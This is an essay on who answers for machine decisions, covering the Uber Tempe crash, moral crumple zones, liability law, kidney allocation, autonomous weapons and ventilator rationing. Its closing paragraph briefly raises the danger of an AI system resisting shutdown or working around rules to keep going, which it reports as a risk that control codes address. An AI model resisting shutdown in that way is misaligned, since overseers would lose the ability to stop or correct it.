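|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Not moving, or traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
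| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, but partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's own test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

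Uber had also limited how the car could brake. To keep the car from braking hard for hazards that weren't there, the software waited one second after detecting an emergency, without alerting the driver. After that, it would brake hard only if that would prevent the crash completely. If a crash was unavoidable, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently, and the driver was supposed to take over. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked as hard as the software allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had reached that force at once, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph.

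The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which turned off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with that braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. During the roughly half hour that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where the NTSB concluded she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. When police re-created the scene four nights later, an officer driving the same car slowly could see a stand-in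 for Herzberg from 637 feet away, a distance that takes more than nine seconds to cover at 45 mph. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause but found that Uber's inadequate "safety culture" had contributed. The company's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety. Until the fall of 2017, each car had carried two people. Uber then replaced the second with a tablet, partly so that it could run more cars, which left one person to watch the road and record events. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers using their phones and fired nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had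 checked Vasquez's recordings. It also blamed Herzberg for crossing, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona for its weak oversight of testing.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time, and changed the software so that it kept its record of an object's movements. In Uber's simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Uber could have made all these changes before the crash, so it is hard to argue that the company could not have foreseen or prevented it.

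The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the criminal case to another county. There, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that gives no reasons. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Uber's employee, Vasquez, with negligent homicide, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

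### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person can similarly protect a machine and its designers. When a complicated system fails, the nearest human operator gets the blame, even if she had little control over it.

Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the level of cooling water, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, but had kept the reactor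 running. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish argues that focusing on those mistakes hid the responsibility of the people who had designed and run the plant.

Vasquez fits this description only in part. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since she could have looked at the road, which was most of her job, and braked. Her case resembles a crumple zone because Uber relied on her attention as the car's main protection in an emergency but did little to check that she was watching, even though people who watch a reliable machine for hours tend to stop paying attention. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which also discusses the Tempe crash, recommends starting with everyone who helped cause the harm or had a duty to prevent it, and then asking which of them were at fault. Under that approach, Vasquez would still be responsible, but she would share the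 responsibility with others.

In a crumple zone, someone takes too much blame, rather than nobody taking any as in a responsibility gap. But fear of a responsibility gap can lead to a crumple zone. If a law requires a person to approve every decision, someone will always be on record as responsible, whether or not she had the time and information to catch the error. The experiments by Awad and colleagues suggest the public would accept this too readily, since participants blamed the human more than the machine when both had failed.

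### Whether some gaps are welcome

Most philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps want to close them. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes welcome them, because many moral choices are tragic. If two patients need the same kidney, whoever chooses between them wrongs or fails someone, even if she chooses as well as anyone could.

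Danaher describes three ways people cope with tragic choices. They can tell themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, which is a delusion. They can make it and live with the guilt, which may be honest but is hard on them. Or they can pass it to somebody else, who then carries the burden instead. If they pass it to a machine, the machine doesn't carry that burden, because it feels no guilt. But the burden disappears only if we don't then look for a person to blame, so we have to accept a gap in responsibility.

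A surgeon who had to choose between two kidney patients might well be grateful to be relieved of the decision. Yet the American kidney formula already spares surgeons most of that burden without creating a gap in responsibility. A committee made the tragic choice in public, years earlier, when it decided how much waiting time should count against expected survival, and its members can still be asked to defend it. They probably suffered less than the surgeon would, because they were not choosing between two people they knew. Danaher's argument would be more relevant if a trained system weighed the patients by itself, so that no person had ever decided what should count. But then the family of the patient who lost could not find out why, and relieving the surgeon seems a poor reason to deny them an explanation.

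The more serious objection is that institutions would exploit such gaps. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* warns that companies and public bodies can hide behind a system's complexity and independence, and that talk of transferring moral responsibility to a machine helps them do it. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how institutions shift accountability to users, or to the system itself, through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices. Uber could have presented Herzberg's death as a tragic and unpredictable result of machine learning, even though the NTSB's report shows that it followed from decisions about braking, staffing and supervision.

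Danaher can answer that this was not a tragic choice. Nobody in Tempe faced two duties that could not both be met, so Uber cannot use his argument as an excuse. This is a good answer in principle, but someone has to decide which cases are tragic, and an institution with something to hide will classify its failures that way. His argument is therefore safest when an independent investigation comes first. If investigators find that the system was well designed and tested, that its aims were defensible, and that someone would have died whatever the decision, people can reasonably stop looking for someone to blame.

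### Compensation, blame and explanation

After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), the criminal court punished Vasquez, and the NTSB explained what had happened. The NTSB doesn't assign blame or legal liability, and its reports are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages. "Who answers?" can therefore mean who pays, who deserves blame, or who has to explain. What philosophers call a responsibility gap is a gap in blame, and the law can provide payment and an explanation without filling it.

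*The Accountability Horizon* uses the name "deflationists" for those who think existing institutions can cope with responsibility gaps. Three arrangements show how far they are right:

| Arrangement | Compensation | Blame | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK law on automated vehicles | Yes, from the insurer first | Mainly the company, through penalties | Yes, from official inspectors |
| Product liability | Yes, if the product was defective | Not required | Only what the lawsuit brings out |
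| Public organ policy | Very little | Spread across many people | Yes for the rules, less for doctors' choices |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to a complete scheme for driverless cars. Before a car may legally drive itself, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and take general responsibility for how it drives. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. She is still responsible for things like insurance, and for the driving once the car has signalled her to take over and given her time to do so. A licensed operator must oversee the journey if nobody on board is in charge of the car.

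If the car drives badly, regulators can fine the company, order changes or withdraw its authorization. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, but not to establish blame. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the car's insurer to pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove anything about software. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

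The Act removes much of the crumple zone, but it does not allow the company to be prosecuted for dangerous driving in the user's place. A family might receive money, a full report and news of a large fine, but see no one convicted of killing their child. Where nobody was negligent, that seems right. The Act would probably not have protected Vasquez, because Uber's car was a test vehicle that depended on her supervision. A milder form of the same problem could arise if a car issues a request to take over when few people could respond well.

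*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reports that some manufacturers had already promised to accept responsibility for any accident their cars cause. It compares this to a proposal by the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens, under which a person of high standing would agree in advance to answer for a military robot. Such a promise settles who pays, but it is less clear whether it settles who deserves blame, since volunteering to take the blame does not make an accident one's fault. It does give the volunteer a strong reason to ask hard questions before the machine is used.

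Under product liability law, someone injured by a defective product can generally claim from the manufacturer without relying on a promise or proving that anyone was careless. But it is hard to show that a trained system was defective when nobody can point to a faulty line of code. The European Union has revised its rules to address this, for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. The new rules treat software as a product and let courts consider the effect of its ability to keep learning, so the maker of Matthias's robot pet could not escape liability simply by saying that the robot had taught itself to gallop. Courts may also presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. However, the victim may receive compensation without ever learning why the machine failed, especially if the company settles.

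Organ allocation is almost the reverse. A patient who loses her place because of a badly designed rule will rarely receive money, and there is usually no single official to blame. The nearest thing to compensation is the waiting time that the US network restored to Black kidney patients. But public bodies publish the rules, take comments on them and can change them, and anyone with the data can work out why one patient ranked above another. Patients get the least explanation when people use their own discretion. An American patient can find out why the formula ranks her fourth for a kidney, but her hospital may never tell her that it turned one down on her behalf.

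## How far the two cases carry over to weapons and other decisions

Six features probably help explain why people may leave kidney allocation and city driving to a machine, and they can serve as a checklist for other decisions:

| Feature | US kidney formula | Waymo's cars on city streets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's death is the aim | Yes; there are too few kidneys | Yes; deaths are accidents |
| People can measure results against an agreed standard | Partly; they dispute what is fair | Yes; injuries per mile |
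| Nobody is trying to defeat the system | Mostly; some doctors may game it | Mostly |
| Errors come slowly enough to correct | Mostly; a bad rule can last for years | Mostly; the cars share software |
| The people affected have a say | Yes, through committees and public comment | Only through their government |
| People can suspend or change the system | Yes, often slowly | Yes, within days |

### Why each feature matters

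We can test for the first feature by imagining that the system works perfectly. A perfect driverless car kills nobody. A perfect kidney formula still leaves some patients without a kidney, but everyone involved would be glad to save them too if more kidneys became available. A weapon built to attack people kills someone when it works perfectly. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between systems designed to be lethal and systems that merely can be. A household hammer can kill, while high explosives may kill nobody if an army uses them only against equipment.

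Patrick Lin has suggested that cars are closer to weapons than this implies. In a passage quoted in New Statesman (2014), he writes that programming a car to hit one kind of object over another seems "an awful lot like a targeting algorithm." Both involve choosing whom to endanger, but the car's makers would prefer that it never had to choose, whereas an army buys a weapon to find targets. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey that discusses cars and weapons together, doubts that such dilemmas offer car programmers anything new.

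Without an agreed standard, it is unclear what "the machine does better" means. Nearly everyone wants fewer injuries on the road. But people argued for ten years about how kidney allocation should weigh extra years of life against fairness, and the compromise became the standard. So people don't need to agree at the start, as long as most of them accept the process for settling the question.

Waymo's record is good evidence of how its cars will perform next month, partly because pedestrians aren't studying them for weaknesses. An opponent who studied a weapon that way could suddenly make even an excellent record a poor guide to its future performance.

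Shared software and shared rules can repeat one error many times, so it matters how many times the error happens before anyone can react. If a fault causes one dangerous mistake a day across a fleet of cars, and regulators take a week to notice it and stop the cars, the fleet makes seven mistakes. If 1,000 drones attack within the same 20 minutes and 2 percent pick the wrong target, they make 20 wrong strikes before anyone knows something is wrong.

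Individual consent can't be essential, because the girl in Santa Monica never agreed to share the street with Waymo's cars or with human drivers. But she and her family live under the government that licenses the cars, and they can complain to it or sue the company.

The two cases also support machine decisions for different reasons. Kidney allocation uses a published rule but has no long record of beating human judgment, while self-driving cars have that record but use a trained system instead of a readable rule. So neither feature can be necessary to justify letting a machine decide, but the two cases give very little support to a system that has neither.

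### Weapons that already choose targets

Michael Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on these weapons. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire ship gun that can shoot down incoming missiles by itself once its operator switches on an algorithm. Another, which Horowitz calls semi-autonomous, is a missile that homes in on enemy radar. Nobody supervises it after the pilot fires it, even if the radar turns out to be on a school roof.

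The Phalanx has several of the six features. It shoots at missiles, its operators can see whether it hit them, and they can turn it off. The radar-seeking missile has fewer, yet armies have accepted it for decades, partly because it is far more accurate than the area bombing of World War II. Anyone who accepts these weapons therefore has to reject a total ban on autonomy in war as well. But both weapons attack objects, and neither has to determine whether a particular person is a lawful target.

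### Arkin's case for robots that obey the laws of war

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might eventually make that decision better than soldiers do. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) lists Arkin's reasons. An army could design a robot to take greater risks to confirm its target than a frightened soldier might. The robot would also have better sensors, feel no fear or anger, avoid some human biases and combine information faster.

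Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave. He cites the attitudes and behavior of American troops in Iraq, which Sparrow accepts as persuasive evidence that soldiers often behave badly. Self-driving cars are similarly compared with actual human drivers, including drunk ones. On Arkin's argument, if a robot would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers an army would otherwise send, the army has to justify sending the soldiers.

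Horowitz has a similar standard. He thinks an autonomous weapon is ready when it is at least as good as existing weapons, and that armies have strong reasons to get this right because their soldiers' lives depend on it. This incentive is real, but it protects those soldiers more than it protects civilians. Soldiers would worry about a weapon that spared five of 100 enemy tanks because it mistook them for buses, but they might not worry about one that destroyed all 100 tanks and occasionally a bus as well.

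### Whether anyone could tell that the robots did better

A robot that hunts armed men has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Machines have become much better at recognizing objects since 2016, when Sparrow thought this was a formidable problem. His other examples remain more convincing. In some places men carry guns as a matter of honor without belonging to any army, and an old tank may be in a playground for children to climb on. A badly wounded soldier is no longer a lawful target, but he may look just like one lying in ambush.

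The law also forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. Suppose destroying a bridge would kill three people who live beside it. Whether that is excessive depends on how much the bridge matters, whether the army could use a smaller bomb and what it would lose by waiting, and two conscientious officers could disagree about the answer.

The philosopher Seumas Miller thinks war is quite unlike giving a destination to a robot-driven car with a detailed, fixed map. Miller (2025) argues that a machine cannot follow a moral principle itself, only a physical substitute for it. His example is a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms with no other bipeds close by. A wounded soldier could fit that description perfectly. Miller goes too far when he infers that machines will probably never match good human judgment in such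 cases, since a system can give the right answers without understanding why they are right. But he is right that people agree less about the answers in these cases than about whether a car should hit a pedestrian.

Even so, anyone can in principle count dead civilians, and if robots clearly killed fewer of them, Arkin would have a strong case. But an honest count is hard to get. American operators of self-driving cars have to report crashes, and the people involved can contradict them. An army that kills the wrong person behind enemy lines may never find out, or may not want to. The law professor Luke Moffett argues that algorithms are already hiding civilian harm in war, and his *The Human Cost of AI in War* (2026) also discusses why precision is not enough to limit that harm.

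Armies may respond to greater precision by attacking more often. If each strike harms half as many civilians but there are three times as many strikes, the total harm rises by 50 percent. The ICRC observes that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have not brought better outcomes for civilians. This is a reason to doubt that better aim alone would bring the benefits Arkin hopes for, though it doesn't refute him, because many things besides the weapons determine how a war is fought.

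Sparrow accepts that robots might prove more reliable than people in some kinds of warfare. Submarines, warplanes and artillery are much easier to distinguish from civilian objects than combatants are from civilians in a city, and there are few civilians under the sea. Robots would still need to recognize surrender, and to recognize when a ship is so badly damaged that its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. On radar, such a ship may look the same as one that is ready to fight. His concession, like Waymo's record, covers only particular settings.

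### What an enemy changes

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones that can continue to a target by themselves if they lose the link in the last kilometer. So the enemy both makes a weapon's behavior harder to predict and creates the reason to remove human control. Nobody has a comparable reason to disguise a school bus from a self-driving car or block the car's call to a remote worker.

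War also makes it risky to wait for evidence. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, warns that competition may lead armies to use systems before fully understanding their limits. California could take Waymo's cars off freeways and leave passengers to find another way to travel, but an army that withdrew a faulty weapon during a battle might be defeated.

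Arkin has suggested letting a person monitor the robot and step in if it is about to do something wrong. Sparrow objects that this gives up much of the robot's advantage, its ability to act faster than people and without a radio link. He thinks having it ask for help only when it is uncertain doesn't solve the problem, because a machine that can't judge a moral question can't reliably tell which questions are difficult. That seems too pessimistic in general, since a system can learn that it often makes mistakes in a certain kind of case, as the Arbitrator does with kidneys, without knowing the answer in any of them. But it needs many past cases with known outcomes to learn this, and an enemy will try to present it with new kinds of cases.

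### Whether Sparrow can oppose both human drivers and robot soldiers

Sparrow and Howard say that driverless cars don't have to be perfect, and that governments should move to them as soon as possible if they would kill fewer people than human drivers do. Yet Sparrow thinks that "better than soldiers" may be entirely the wrong standard for a weapon, and that perfection may be the right one when civilians' lives are at stake. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three.

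This looks inconsistent. A driver who negligently kills a pedestrian can't excuse herself by citing the national average either, but Sparrow and Howard would still allow a company to sell a car that it knows will eventually kill somebody. A commander who uses a robot with a known error rate is in much the same position as the company. If his robot must be perfect, it is hard to see why the company's car need only be safer than human drivers.

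Sparrow might say that civilians in a war zone have no fair choice. Even if they would rather face robots than badly trained 19-year-olds with guns, he thinks their consent is in many ways coerced, since the army is offering them one threat in place of another. Pedestrians also have to choose between two dangers they never asked for. But most pedestrians benefit from the roads and can vote for the people who regulate them, whereas civilians under attack by a foreign army may get nothing in return. This difference explains why civilians may have a complaint against the army whatever it sends, but not why the army should send the option more likely to kill them.

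Sparrow's argument about respect does more to reconcile the two views. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must treat him as a person. A soldier can do this when he recognizes that someone is a fighter and decides to shoot. If a robot chooses whom to shoot, in some sense nobody has decided that this man should die. A car that hits someone by accident doesn't raise this problem, because nobody was intentionally doing anything to her. So Sparrow can consistently judge cars by how many people they hurt while refusing to judge weapons by that alone.

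But Sparrow concedes that the argument depends on convention if the robot is just a tool. The commander is then the one who kills, as an officer does when she fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away without knowing who is there. Most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and Sparrow thinks this shared feeling makes it disrespectful, much as shared customs determine what counts as mistreating a corpse. That may be enough to justify a treaty, but conventions can change, and people might get used to robots as they got used to missiles.

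Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who had earlier argued that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, reject this argument. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), their reply to Sparrow's article of the same title, they find no real difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. They add that sending robots is compatible with respect if the army may send soldiers and the robots would be expected to kill fewer civilians. Suppose soldiers would kill five civilians in an attack and robots would kill two. Sparrow's two positions are consistent, but holding the second here seems to mean letting three more civilians die so that enemy fighters can be killed more respectfully. He would do better to argue that a ban has to cover a whole class of weapons, and that armies would seldom have good evidence for numbers like these.

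In September 2026, Sparrow told Jacobin (*The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*) that a Russian drone reported to have killed three Ukrainian civilians had little left to decide, because people had sent it toward a particular gas station and designed it to crash into propane tanks. The killing of civilians and the use of a widely available Nvidia chip seemed new to him. He found it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tank from a tractor, but easier to see a problem with something like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets. He expects armies to hand over more and more targeting decisions to machines unless people act together to stop it.

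The Ukrainian case also shows that aiming at objects does not keep people safe. A rule against targeting people might not have covered this drone, since it was looking for gas tanks. The ICRC's proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature presumably would have covered it, because a gas station is not military by nature.

### Rationing ventilators

In a severe pandemic, hospitals may have more patients who need a ventilator than machines to keep them breathing. As with kidneys, there is a shortage and everyone wants to save lives. It is much harder to agree on what that means. Here are three invented patients who need the last ventilator:

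| Patient | Chance of survival without it | Chance with it | Years left if they survive | Average years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, 28 | 40% | 70% | 50 | 15.0 |
| Omar, 52 | 10% | 60% | 28 | 14.0 |
| Joan, 74 | 5% | 45% | 12 | 4.8 |

A hospital that wants to save the most lives should choose Omar, whose chance of survival rises by 50 percentage points. If it wants to save the most years of life, it should choose Ines, and if it treats patients in order of arrival and Joan came first, it should choose Joan. Better predictions can't settle which of these rules is right. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also see the difficulty of agreeing on values as a main obstacle to using AI to allocate livers, but they point out that using an algorithm at least requires people to state their values and decide how much each should count.

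People can write values into a decision-making system, or the system can learn from past decisions. Learning from past decisions looks like a poor method for ventilators, because hospitals have rarely had to ration them and exhausted doctors may have improvised the few decisions on record. That leaves a rule that people debate and publish before the emergency, which is the part of the kidney precedent that carries over best.

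The predictions carry over less well. In 2020 many American hospitals planned to ration ventilators using SOFA, a score that adds up points for the failure of six organ systems. Doctors had designed it in the 1990s to describe how organ failure develops, mainly in patients with severe infections, and nobody knew how well it would predict survival in a new disease.

Worse, rationing can hide the score's mistakes. Suppose it gives 300 patients only a 20 percent chance of surviving on a ventilator, so none of them gets one, and nearly all die. If half would have survived on a ventilator, the hospital's records would not show it, and the deaths would seem to confirm the score. Patients who do get a ventilator may need it for weeks, so in a short wave, hospitals could make most of their decisions before they had useful results. If a whole state used the same score, its hospitals would also make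 the same errors at about the same time.

Ventilators also differ from kidneys because a hospital can take one away from a patient who is doing badly and give it to someone else. His death would still not be the aim, but many people would consider this much closer to killing him than leaving him lower on a list. The kidney formula offers no precedent for this decision, since it never involves taking a working kidney from one patient to give to another.

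The precedents therefore support letting a computer apply an agreed rule, but not letting a trained system decide for itself who should get a ventilator. A doctor may also have time to check the facts, which would be useful if the score leaves out something about a patient. But letting her reorder the patients as she liked would bring back the problem of the surgeon at 3 a.m., with more people waiting.

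### Approving each decision and keeping the power to stop

On November 30, 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office. In September, Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its models that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal, an education technology publication. Neither statement clearly rules out the kidney formula or driverless cars, because "control" could mean approving each decision or being able to stop the system.

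Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, control exists at several levels, and people can lose it at a lower level without losing it higher up. Nobody controls a Waymo at the instant it brakes for a child, but California controls whether Waymo's cars may drive there. Conversely, a caseworker who approves every finding of a bad fraud program has some control over each case but may have no power to end the program.

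The two cases count strongly against requiring a person to approve every decision. Such a rule would forbid driverless cars, and a person who had to approve the order of every organ match run would either repeat the computer's work or add her own preferences. But people can suspend or change both systems, and either would be much harder to defend if they couldn't.

That power is of little use unless somebody notices the problem. Chin and colleagues argue that control requires a working loop in which people (or the systems they use) sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. The US transplant network could have forbidden the race adjustment at any time but took more than two decades to do so. Changing the equation was easy, but for most of that time the network failed to notice the problem and decide to act.

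People also need an alternative to use if the machines have to be stopped. If Sparrow and Howard's ban on human driving took effect and carmakers stopped fitting steering wheels, a regulator who found a dangerous fault in the cars could stop them only by stranding millions of people. She would still have the legal power to do so but might not dare to use it. Anyone who wants to give a decision to machines completely should therefore count the loss of this safeguard as a disadvantage, even if the machines are much better on average.

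For weapons, the question is whether people can still be in control after launch if nobody can intervene. Miller would prohibit weapons that leave the human out of the loop, but would allow some with a human on the loop under strict conditions. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) disagrees, arguing that a commander can have meaningful control by limiting a weapon's targets and use in advance. He compares this to a thermostat that he can set only in the morning. If he forgets to allow for an afternoon visit from a colleague who gets ill in cold rooms, the mistake is his, but the thermostat is still under his control.

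The comparison works for responsibility but less well for safety, because a cold room is easier to put right than a mistaken attack. How well a limit set in advance protects people depends on how much harm the weapon could do within it. Suppose a drone carries one small warhead and can attack only tanks, for half an hour, in an area that civilians have left. If it hits the wrong thing, the commander can decide not to launch another, which is roughly the control California has over Waymo. With a nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo, which Miller would certainly ban, the first mistake could be so terrible that being able to withdraw the rest would hardly matter.

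Microsoft's draft code also requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements address the danger that an AI system might resist human control, which the kidney formula and driverless cars hardly raise. When OPTN changes the formula, the computer applies the new one, and when California bars Waymo from freeways, the company has to obey. So far, people who wanted to stop either system have had to persuade or overrule other people. The two cases are no evidence that an AI system that could find ways to keep going would be as easy to stop.
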